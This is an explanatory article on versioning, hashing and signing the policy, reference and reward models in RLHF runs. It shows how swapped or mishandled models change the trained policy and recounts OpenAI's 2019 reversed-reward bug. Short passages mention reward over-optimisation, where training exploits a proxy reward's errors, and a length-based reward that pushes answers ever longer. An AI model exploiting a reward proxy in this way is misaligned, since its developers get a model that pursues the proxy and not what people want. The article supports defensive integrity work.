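# Versioning and Integrity Verification of the Models Used in RLHF Training Runs

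## What is an RLHF run, and which models does it load?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It is one of several stages that turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Besides the model in training, an RLHF run normally loads a reward model to score the answers, and often another model to measure how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Versioning these models means identifying each one precisely enough that a team can tell, months later, which one it used. Integrity verification means checking that the files a run loads are the files the team approved. Both are needed because a training program will accept almost any model of the right format in each role. If a run loads last month's reward model instead of this month's, it can still finish normally but produce a different model.

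The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a text-continuing model on examples of questions with good answers. Next they have people compare several answers and mark which are better, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They usually build the reward model from the same fine-tuned model. The last stage is the RLHF run itself, in which reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers earn higher scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here are the words of an answer, so the model the run starts from is called the base policy.

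### One training step

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a fairly simple method that illustrates the cycle well. *RLOO Trainer*, a page in the manual for TRL, describes it. TRL is an open-source training library published by Hugging Face, a company that also hosts a public hub of models. Before the first step, the software loads the base policy. This becomes the trained policy, whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) will change during the run. A frozen copy of the base policy serves as the reference policy.

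The software then draws a batch of prompts, and the trained policy generates several answers to each one (two by default for RLOO in TRL). The reward model scores every answer. The reference policy generates no answers, but computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the trained policy's answers. The software compares these probabilities with the trained policy's, converts the difference into a penalty, and subtracts the penalty from the score.

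Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The trained policy and the reference policy give every token in B the same probability, so B has no penalty. They differ on one token in A, which has a probability of 0.5 under the trained policy and 0.25 under the reference policy. The natural logarithm of 0.5/0.25 is about 0.69, so a penalty weight of 0.05 lowers A's reward from 1.2 to about 1.165. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Here there are only two answers, so A has an advantage of about 0.765 and B has one of about minus 0.765. The software adjusts the trained policy's weights to make A more probable and B less probable, then repeats the cycle with new prompts. No person reads A or B during this step, so human judgement enters it only through the reward model's score.

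Large runs often keep an extra copy of the trained policy in a separate program, such as vLLM, that generates text faster than the training code. The *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, another open-source library, warns that the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens because they do the arithmetic differently. Comparing outputs is therefore an unreliable way to verify a model, since two correct copies may differ in the last digits. Comparing files avoids this problem because correct copies of a file match in every byte.

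### The objective

Over many steps the procedure pushes the trained policy towards the largest possible value of

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is an answer that the trained policy generates for it. The trained policy is π_θ, and θ is its weights, the only quantity in the expression that the run adjusts. The reference policy is π_ref. The reward model's score for the answer is r(x, y), and E[ ] is the average over prompts and answers.

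KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The software estimates it for a single answer by dividing each token's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy, then adding up the logarithms of these ratios. In the example, this sum is 0.69. Its average over answers from the trained policy is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. The sum is zero at the first step of an ordinary run because the reference policy is a copy of the base policy and training has not yet changed the trained policy. The factor β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the scores, so a higher β keeps the trained policy closer to the reference.

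The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. The RLHF Book calls the reward model's score a proxy at best and warns of over-optimisation, in which training exploits the proxy's errors instead of improving the answers.

### Which models each method loads

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method for RLHF, uses four models. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* names them as the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model. The value model predicts, partway through an answer, how much reward the finished answer will earn. PPO compares the actual reward with that prediction, whereas RLOO compares it with the rewards of the other answers. OpenRLHF, which calls the trained policy the actor and the value model the critic, updates both. A PPO run therefore changes two models, although developers normally want only the policy afterwards.

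Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. In the version that Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes, the trained policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, eight by default, and the software converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Because of that division, a reward model that scores from 0 to 100 and one that scores from 0 to 1 produce the same advantages if their scores have the same relative spacing. GRPO adds the KL term to the training loss as a separate term, whereas RLOO includes it in the reward.

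Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the reward model altogether. Rafailov and colleagues, whose abstract Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* reproduces, started from the fact that the best policy under the RLHF objective has a closed formula, and used it to train directly on the human comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss for one example is

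−log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where π(y|x) is the probability a policy gives to answer y after prompt x, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the trained policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference policy does. The reference policy appears in both fractions, so DPO cannot run in this form without one. The role of the reward model passes to the dataset of comparisons.

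Libraries also differ in where the reference policy comes from. Hugging Face's PPO trainer lets the user supply one and otherwise copies the policy; its DPO trainer works similarly. Its RLOO trainer had a separate setting for the reference until version 0.22.0, which removed it, and now always derives the reference from the model being trained. Without a separate setting, the user cannot accidentally load a reference policy that differs from the base policy, but a wrong base policy will also be used as the reference.

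The reference policy does not always stay frozen either. An option in the RLOO and GRPO trainers, off by default, blends the trained policy into the reference every 512 steps, with a weight of 0.6 on the trained policy. After the first blend, the reference policy no longer matches any file the team approved beforehand.

### Runs without a reference policy

Setting β to zero removes the KL term, so the software has no reason to load a reference policy. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer sets β to zero by default. Hugging Face calls leaving the term out common practice and cites several recent studies, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, that found GRPO trains well without it. The practice is not universal. The recipes for reproducing published work in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* set β to 0.0 for Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a variant of GRPO, but to 0.001 for a run modeled on DeepSeek-R1,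 a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Another library, verl, has a default coefficient of 0.001 for a KL penalty inside the reward, according to verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*.

| Library and method | Models in the run | Default weight of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, PPO | trained policy, reference, reward model, value model | 0.05 |
| Hugging Face, RLOO | trained policy, reference, reward model | 0.05 |
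| Hugging Face, GRPO | trained policy, reward model | 0.0 |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | trained policy, reference, reward model, value model | 0.01 |
| OpenRLHF, GRPO | trained policy, reference, reward model | 0.01 |
| verl, PPO with the penalty in the reward | trained policy, reference, reward model, value model | 0.001 |

The OpenRLHF values are from version 0.10.2, and the GRPO value is from TRL's development version when 1.6.0 was the stable release. Defaults can change between releases. A reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* uses a default β of 0.04 for the GRPO trainer. A forum reply is weak evidence, but its arithmetic is consistent with the loss the user reported. If the reply is correct, a script that doesn't set β would load a reference policy under one release of TRL but not under a later one. A record of which models a run used is therefore incomplete without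 the library version.

The methods also change. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* lists DPO, RLOO and GRPO among the library's stable trainers, while the PPO trainer is now in the experimental part of the code.

### How the software finds its models

In TRL, the user can specify the model to train by its name on Hugging Face's public hub or by the path to a local directory. In a hub name such as Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the part before the slash is the owner and the rest is the model. The RLOO and GRPO trainers accept a reward model in the same two forms.

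One of the example commands for PPO loads its fine-tuned policy from cleanrl/EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__sft__tldr and its reward model from cleanrl/EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__reward__tldr, two names that differ in a single word. Another command on the same page, which Hugging Face offers as a quick test that the trainer works, uses EleutherAI/pythia-1b-deduped for both the policy and the reward model. This is a general language model that was not trained to score answers, and the page calls it a dummy reward model. That is harmless in a test, but the command shows that the trainer can run without a real reward model. The configuration's default for both paths is pythia-160m, a still smaller general language model.

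OpenRLHF offers three sources of reward for runs in which each prompt gets one answer:

- a trained reward model, which the user names in the setting `--reward.model_name_or_path`;
- a scoring server, a separate program that holds the reward model and returns scores over the network, whose address goes into `--reward.remote_url`;
- a local Python file with a scoring function, whose path goes into that same `--reward.remote_url`.

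The Python file suits tasks whose answers a program can check, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical result with the known one. The RLHF Book treats this as a separate kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and OpenRLHF's standard example applies it to mathematics problems. Such a run has no reward model to verify, but the code used in its place can be just as wrong.

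With a scoring server, the trainer's settings do not identify the reward model. In OpenRLHF's example, the server's start command includes the model name, OpenRLHF/Llama-3-8b-rm-700k, but the trainer's command contains only the server's address, http://localhost:5000/get_reward. Whoever runs the server can switch to another model without changing the trainer's settings. The other two forms, a directory path and a file name, locate the files but don't identify their contents. They stay the same when somebody overwrites the directory's contents or edits the file.

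### Version, hash, signature and provenance

A version is a label, such as "v3" or a date, used to distinguish one state of a model from another. People assign these labels and can forget to update them when the model changes.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. The hash of a file containing only the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, but with a capital H it begins with 185f8db3. In practice, any change to the bytes changes the hash, so a team that recorded the hash of an approved model can later recompute it to check whether the file has changed.

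A signature ties a hash to a person or an organisation. The signer creates it with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the hash. Several formats can store signatures alongside a model's files. A model's provenance is the record of who made it and from which data, code and earlier models.

Say a team approves reward model v3. It records the file's hash, the head of the team signs that hash, and a provenance record identifies the training job and the June comparisons used to produce the file. An engineer later retrains the model on July's comparisons and saves the result over the old file, still labeled v3. The new file's hash does not match the recorded one, and the signature is not valid for the new file because it covers the old hash. The provenance record still describes the old model accurately, but that model has been overwritten.

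The example separates three questions: which version a file is, whether its bytes are unchanged, and whether the model is any good. A label answers the first if someone has bound it to particular bytes. A hash answers the second if the hash used for comparison comes from a place that the person who changed the file could not also change. The third requires testing, because labels and hashes do not measure quality. Hugging Face's lesson on writing reward functions includes a few lines of Python that score an answer by its number of tokens. A team could version, hash and sign that file and document its origin, and every check would pass on every run while the trained policy learned to write longer and longer answers.

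## What happens to the trained model if one of the three is the wrong one?

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which is the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly. A short calculation gives this policy for any reward model, reference policy and β, and so shows how far a wrong reward model or reference policy moves it. The base policy does not appear in the solution, but a wrong one still changes the result of a real run, because real runs stop short of the solution.

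### The best policy under the objective

Consider one prompt, and let π be any probability distribution over answers, whether or not a neural network could reproduce it. The objective for π is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where each Σ runs over every possible answer y. The first sum is the average score and the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Taking out a common factor of −β gives

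−β · Σ π(y) · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket collapses into a single logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if its values added up to one. Call their total Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Written in terms of π*, the objective becomes

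−β · KL( π ‖ π* ) + β · log Z

The term log Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. This holds for every prompt.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation in an appendix. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

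Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it sums over every possible answer, but it cancels when one compares two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

In the earlier example, answers A and B have scores of 1.2 and 0.4. If the reference policy assigns them equal probability and β is 0.05, the exponent is (1.2 − 0.4)/0.05, or 16, so the best policy gives A about 8.9 million times as often as B.

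Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior, the scores are the evidence and π* is the posterior. They also distinguish two failures, choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. A wrong reward model or reference policy causes the first, and a wrong base policy can cause the second.

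### A wrong reward model

Suppose the substitute scores one answer δ higher than the approved reward model does and scores all the others the same. The formula then multiplies that answer's odds by exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. This would raise the answer's probability from one in 10,000 under the approved reward model to about 69% under the substitute.

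An error of 0.5 is not large for a typical reward model. Developers commonly train reward models under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of people preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the sigmoid function. A gap of 0.5 therefore means a 62% chance that people prefer A. So if people are evenly split between two answers and the substitute reward model predicts 62 to 38, the best policy shifts the odds between them 22,000-fold.

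Some differences between reward models have no effect. Only score gaps between answers to the same prompt enter the formula, so a substitute that adds 3 to every score leaves the optimum unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. They also show that comparison data cannot determine this amount, so two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and still score at different levels. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, partly for this reason.

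Rescaling the scores does matter under the plain objective, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In the example, doubling raises the exponent from 16 to 32, which makes A about 79 trillion times as probable as B.

### What reward normalisation removes

GRPO's normalisation cancels a constant offset or positive rescaling in the substitute reward model's scores. If the substitute reverses the sign of the scores, every advantage changes sign, and training pushes towards the answers that the approved model scores lowest.

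Normalizing the scores also doesn't remove changes in their relative spacing. Suppose the approved reward model gives four answers scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a substitute overrates only the last answer, giving it 10, the advantages become about −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. Training now makes the third answer less probable instead of more, even though its score has not changed.

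Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that when a group has only two answers, the better one gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are. A substitute reward model therefore affects the comparison only if it changes which answer scores higher. Adding 0.5 to the score of an answer that was already ahead has no effect, but adding 0.01 swaps the two advantages if it reverses a near-tie.

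Normalisation gives less protection when a run adds several rewards together. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines pass-or-fail marks with the continuous scores of a reward model. Before GRPO starts, the fine-tuned policy generates a large set of answers, which the software uses to calculate a fixed rescaling for each reward. If somebody swaps the reward model after this calibration, the rescaling no longer fits. A substitute whose scores had a range 100 times as wide would dominate the total, and GRPO's own normalisation could not correct this because it is applied after the rewards are added. The calibration also depends on the policy that generated the answers.

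### A wrong reference policy

An answer's odds at the optimum scale with its odds under the reference policy. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.000001 in the approved reference policy and 0.01 in the substitute. Its odds rise about 10,000-fold, or 9.2 nats, the natural-log unit used for KL. To cancel the change, the reward model would have to lower the behaviour's score relative to the alternatives by a further 9.2 × β, which is about 0.46 at β = 0.05.

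| β | Change in odds when the reward model adds 0.5 to a score | Reward gap needed to cancel the reference swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2.7-fold | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | about 150-fold | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | about 22,000-fold | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | about 5 × 10²¹-fold | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | about 10²¹⁷-fold | 0.009 |

A high β keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, so a wrong reference does more damage and a wrong reward model does less. OpenRLHF and verl default to β values of 0.01 and 0.001 for PPO, and at these values the reward model almost entirely determines the optimal policy.

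A substitute that differs only slightly from the right model can produce a gap of 9.2 nats. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. If the substitute makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more probable.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, measured how lopsided reference policies already are. They generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two openly available language models, and computed the first answer's share of the probability that the reference policy gave to the pair. The share was often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length are the cause. If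 a reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the optimal trained policy does too, whatever finite score the answer receives. A substituted reference policy can therefore suppress a wanted behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, as easily as it can introduce an unwanted one.

GRPO follows a different formula. Vojnovic and Yun show that, once the policy has settled, the penalty in the original GRPO acts like the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained policy. The settled policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by 1/(1 − a/β), where a is how much the answer's expected advantage exceeds the average.

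The simplest case in the analysis has two possible answers, a fixed score for each, and groups of two. With β at 0.05, the higher-scoring answer reaches a probability of at least 95%, however rare it is in the reference policy, as long as its probability there is not zero. The lower-scoring answer keeps about one twenty-first of its reference probability. If the substitute reference gives an unwanted behaviour a probability of 0.01, GRPO reduces it to about one in 2,100. Under the exponential formula, a reward gap of 0.5 would reduce it to less than one in two million. GRPO is therefore less sensitive to the reference policy when the reward model scores a behaviour higher, but it removes an unwanted behaviour less thoroughly. The analysis ignores clipping, which limits each GRPO update.

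All this applies only when β is above zero. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as TRL's default β in early 2025, which supports the forum reply that used the same figure.

### A wrong base policy

The derivation does not refer to the weights from which training starts. The formal reason, given in *EXACT* (2026), is that the objective is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities for any β above zero. It therefore has a single maximum, and a procedure that kept increasing the objective would reach that maximum from any starting point.

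That guarantee applies to a procedure that can adjust every answer's probability freely. A training run adjusts a network's weights, so changing one answer's probability also changes others, and the objective may have more than one peak as a function of the weights. In practice, PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes that only approximate this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

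Runs also end early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run when the KL divergence reaches a chosen threshold. If early stopping, rather than the penalty, keeps the trained policy close to where it started, the base policy has much of the influence that the formula gives to the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues also expect early stopping to reduce the reference policy's influence without eliminating it.

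Sampling is a further obstacle, because the reward model scores only the answers that the trained policy generates. Suppose a run generates 100,000 answers to prompts that could bring out some unwanted behaviour. If the approved base policy shows the behaviour with a probability of 0.000001 and training doesn't alter this much, there is only about a 10% chance that it appears even once. A substitute with a probability of 0.01 would produce it about 1,000 times at that rate. The same reward model could then discourage the behaviour, or reinforce it by mistakenly scoring it highly. In the approved run, the reward model would probably never score the behaviour, though its probability could still drift as training changes the shared weights.

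When β is zero, even the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. If several tie, any mixture is equally good. Ties are normal in runs where a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A clear solution and a baffling one both earn 1, so which one the trained policy gives depends largely on the base policy's existing tendencies.

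The RLHF Book argues that the pretrained model determines most of the final model's potential, and that RLHF needs a strong starting point. It also reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by revising the training that follows pretraining, while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Two candidates for the base policy can therefore come from the same pretrained model and share a family name, yet behave very differently.

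When the software copies the reference policy from the base policy, using the wrong base policy also changes the training target, so the derivation can't be used to conclude that the starting point doesn't matter.

### What experiments have measured

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied the base policy, the reference policy and β separately. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO on 64,000 comparisons. The score comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. Before DPO, mistral-7b scored 7.57 and tulu-2-7b scored 8.50. These are the results with β at 0.1:

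| Base policy | Own copy as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 |
| tulu-2-7b | 9.38 | degenerated | 10.31 |

Within each row, only the reference policy differs. Replacing it raised mistral-7b's score from 14.03 to 19.58 with one substitute and lowered it to 10.99 with the other, which was the stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference policy has to resemble the model in training, for example by sharing a pretrained ancestor. The improvement matters as much as the drop for integrity checking, because a team that loaded the Mistral substitute by mistake would see a better benchmark score and have little reason to investigate.

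Within each column of substitutes, only the base policy changes, and the results again differ widely. With the Mistral reference and β raised to 1.0, the two runs had the same target in theory, and both completed, but mistral-7b scored 20.25 and tulu-2-7b scored 7.85.

β mattered too, even with the approved models in place. With its own copy as the reference, tulu-2-7b scored 10.46 at β = 0.02 and 7.86 at 0.01, and it degenerated at 0.005. Xiao and colleagues, who used PPO on Llama-2-7B, saw a milder effect over a higher range. When they raised β from 0.1 to 1.0, the average length of an answer fell from 131 to 108 and the trained policy's preferences moved further from the reward model's.

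These experiments confirm that all three choices affect the result, but they don't test whether the effects are as large as the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, and DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of the model's own new answers. A benchmark average also cannot show whether one rare behaviour became 10,000 times as common.

### Which training curves would look normal

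A run computes its reward curve with the reward model it loaded and its KL curve with the reference policy it loaded. The reward curve therefore rises when training succeeds in satisfying that reward model, even if it is the wrong one. DPO runs usually track accuracy instead of a reward curve, measured as the share of comparisons that the model ranks correctly relative to the reference policy. Liu and colleagues recorded an accuracy of 0.750 for the tulu-2-7b run that degenerated at β = 0.005 and 0.773 for the healthy run at β = 0.1, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

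The entries below cover runs with a reward model. They follow from the formulas and not from measurements.

| Swap | Effect on the trained policy | Training curves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that overrates some answers | Gives those answers far more often | Reward and KL look normal |
| Reward model with its sign reversed | Favours the answers the approved model scores lowest | Reward and KL look normal |
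| Reward model with a constant offset | No change at the optimum | KL looks normal; reward sits at a different level |
| Reward model on a wider scale, without normalisation | Same as a lower β | Reward has a normal shape but a wider range; KL tends to climb further |
| Reward model on a wider scale, GRPO with a single reward | No change | KL looks normal; reward has a wider range |
| Reference policy only | Moves towards the substitute's habits | Reward can look normal; KL starts above zero |
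| Base policy, with the reference copied from it | Starts with the substitute's habits and stays near them | KL looks normal and starts at zero; reward may start at a different level |
| Base policy only, β above zero | Same optimum in theory, but keeps some of the substitute's habits in practice | Reward can look normal; KL starts above zero |
| Base policy, β at zero | Keeps whichever of the substitute's habits the reward does not penalise | Reward can look normal; there is no reference for a KL curve |

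## How does the wrong model get loaded by accident?

Most of these swaps can happen without an attacker. A name may start pointing to new files, or the software may mishandle the right files by filling in a missing part, pairing a model with the wrong companion file or applying the scores incorrectly. Version records and hashes catch most cases of wrong files, but they help much less when the software misuses the right ones or when developers approve a change that turns out badly.

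### Names that point to different files

The Hugging Face Hub keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a record of every saved change, or commit. A branch is a label that moves to the newest commit in a series. A script that gives only a model's name loads the newest commit on the main branch. If the owner uploads new weights there, the same script loads a different model the next time it runs.

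Training jobs can upload weights automatically. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer does this only if the user turns the feature on. It then uploads at every save, by default every 500 steps, and sends the files to the main branch unless the user chooses another destination. A second run that loads the model from main before the first run finishes would use a half-trained model as its base policy. Pinning the second run's script to one commit prevents this.

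Users can also get an old model when they expect a new one. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes two reward models trained on about 80,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The larger one held first place on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. But 4,957 of the pairs, about 6%, shared a lot of wording with RewardBench's prompts, so a high score could partly result from training on similar prompts. Skywork, the developer, removed those pairs, released new models as v0.2, and strongly recommends them over v0.1 for any work involving RewardBench.

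The older model stayed on the hub as Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and the new one is Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, so a user who leaves off the "-v0.2" suffix gets the older model. Skywork released both, so a valid Skywork signature would not reveal the mix-up, but comparing the file's hash with that of the approved version would. A hash check would not help a team that had approved the older model before the correction, because that team would need to hear about the new release.

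Skywork's file listing shows that the older model's repository also had 20 commits on main, including one that changed config.json. The software uses the settings in this file to build the model, so changing them can change the scores even if the weights stay the same. Hashing only the weight files would not detect such a change.

### A scoring layer filled with random numbers

Developers usually make a reward model by adding a scoring layer to a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes this as a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number. If a saved model lacks this layer, Hugging Face's loading software can create one with random weights, print a warning and continue loading. Hugging Face's quick test for PPO creates its dummy reward model this way from a general language model, which has no scoring layer.

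The same thing can happen to a reward model that a team has trained. To save memory, developers often freeze a model's weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. LoRA is the most common type. *Reward trainer*, a manual page for TRL, warns that developers who train a reward adapter on an ordinary language model must list the scoring layer among the parts to save. Otherwise, the software neither trains that layer nor saves it with the adapter.

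A random scoring layer gives the same answer the same score each time during a run, so the reward curve can rise as it does with any other wrong reward model. GRPO's normalisation also magnifies tiny, meaningless differences between scores. Unless the team fixes the random seed, a second run draws a different layer and trains towards a different target. The saved file's hash matches both times because the layer was already missing from the file when the team recorded the hash. Treating the warning as an error would stop the run.

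Engineers may not notice the warning, because some reward models produce similar ones when they load correctly. In *Some weights of the model checkpoint at Ray2333/GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg were not used*, a discussion on the hub, a user asked whether such a message was a problem. The reply explained that the code loads the model twice and does not use the scoring layer the first time, so the warning was expected and harmless. A warning that the software has filled in missing weights with new values means something different, but it looks similar in a long log.

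### The wrong tokenizer or chat template

A tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens, and each family of models has its own numbering. Skywork's larger reward model comes from Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and its smaller one comes from Llama 3.1, which has about 128,000. If a run pairs Gemma's tokenizer with the Llama model, it will probably crash as soon as a token's number exceeds about 128,000. The reverse pairing is more dangerous because it produces no error. Every Llama token number also exists in Gemma's vocabulary but stands for different text, so the reward model scores gibberish.

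Hugging Face's GRPO trainer uses the reward model's name to load its tokenizer unless the user supplies one. If there are several reward models, the user can supply a list of tokenizers, which must match the list of reward models in length and order. Software can easily detect a list of the wrong length, but two swapped tokenizers may go unnoticed.

A chat template is the pattern of markers that separates a user's words from the assistant's. Hugging Face's DPO trainer applies the template to conversational data automatically, so a change to the template alters the model's input even if the training script stays the same. A reward model trained on one format may score text in another less reliably. This error is harder to spot than a wrong tokenizer because the text remains readable.

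The chat template is usually stored with the tokenizer's files, so a hash covering those files and the weights would reveal an edit to it. If two authentic files were wrongly paired, the hash would still match. Catching that error requires a run manifest, which records the exact model version, code and settings used for each role in a run, including each model's tokenizer.

### Lost reward scaling

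Some teams measure the average and spread of a reward model's scores after training it, then use these two numbers to shift and rescale every score during the RLHF run. If they store the numbers in a script or a separate settings file, a later run can load the right reward model without them.

Suppose the raw scores have a standard deviation of 4, and the approved setup divides them by 4. Omitting that division has the same effect under the plain objective as reducing β from 0.05 to 0.0125. GRPO normally cancels the change when there is only one reward, but Hugging Face warns that turning off GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the size of each update depend on the raw scale.

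Losing the shift also matters when it changes the scores of only some answers. This can happen in runs that give certain answers a fixed score instead of the reward model's. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave a score of −1 to summaries without a line break in the required place. That is a penalty when normal scores average around zero. If a lost shift lowered the average to −5, −1 would be higher than the scores of most properly formed summaries, and training would favour the malformed ones.

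One remedy is to build the centring into the reward model's weights, which the file's hash covers. Hugging Face's reward trainer can do this by adding the square of the sum of the two answers' scores to the training loss, which pushes the scores towards an average of zero. The option is off by default, and it does not set the scale of the scores.

### A reference policy made by switching off an adapter

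When the trained policy consists of a frozen model and an adapter, the software can save memory by switching the adapter off and using the frozen model as the reference policy. The documentation for PyTorch's *disable_adapter* gives DPO as an example of this use. This works when the frozen model is the approved base policy, but can fail when the base policy is itself a frozen model plus an adapter.

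Say a team fine-tunes a pretrained model with an adapter and then continues training the same adapter with DPO. If the training code switches the adapter off to get the reference policy, it removes the earlier fine-tuning too. The reference policy is then the pretrained model, which may continue a question instead of answering it. The team could avoid this by merging the first adapter into the model's weights before adding a new one, or by keeping a frozen copy of the first adapter for the reference policy.

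Users don't always know which model the trainer has chosen. In a GitHub issue about a notebook for training Mistral-7B, alvarobartt pointed out that DPO with LoRA needs no separate reference policy, and other users reported that removing it solved their errors. In *Ref_model in DPOTrainer*, a forum thread, another user found that a run worked only without an explicit reference policy. They assumed that the trainer would make its own copy and asked whether leaving the setting empty would change anything. With an adapter, the trainer normally switches the adapter off instead of making a copy. Neither user reported a wrong reference policy, but in both discussions people fixed a crash by changing a setting that also determines the training target.

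An adapter needs the right underlying model wherever a run uses it. In *rlhf-gpt2-pipeline*, Shan published an example reward model as a 1.78 MB adapter and later changed the path to its underlying model in the configuration. The adapter's hash covers only the adapter file, so the check has to include the configuration and the underlying model's files too. The run manifest also has to record which combination of adapter and underlying model serves as the reference policy.

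### History: the reversed reward of 2019

The best-known reward accident happened three years before InstructGPT, in the experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. OpenAI trained language models on four tasks, including continuing a passage with positive sentiment. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty.

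Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, according to the paper. The arithmetic suggests why. If the reward includes the KL penalty, as in RLOO, the intended quantity is

r − β · KL

and reversing all of it gives

−r + β · KL

This pays the trained policy for moving away from the reference policy, so training favours text that the reference policy considers wildly improbable. Reversing the penalty's own sign as well gives

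−r − β · KL

The penalty now worked as intended and only the preferences were reversed, so training pushed towards text that was fluent but had the lowest possible scores.

OpenAI had told its labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. With the reward reversed, such text earned the highest reward, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while the run continued and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line, could have let any labeller halt the training.

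This failure can happen even when every model file is correct, so a hash check on the models would not have caught it. A record of the code version could have helped the researchers find the faulty edit afterwards. To prevent the failure, they would have needed to test the new code, for instance by checking that a clearly good continuation still received a higher reward than a clearly bad one.

The paper also reports problems with simultaneously collecting human labels, training the reward model and training the policy. A bug in any of these tasks could break the whole process, and the parts were hard to test separately. The paper recommends collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model during each round of policy training. Freezing also simplifies integrity checking, because a frozen reward model has one set of files to approve and record.

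### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

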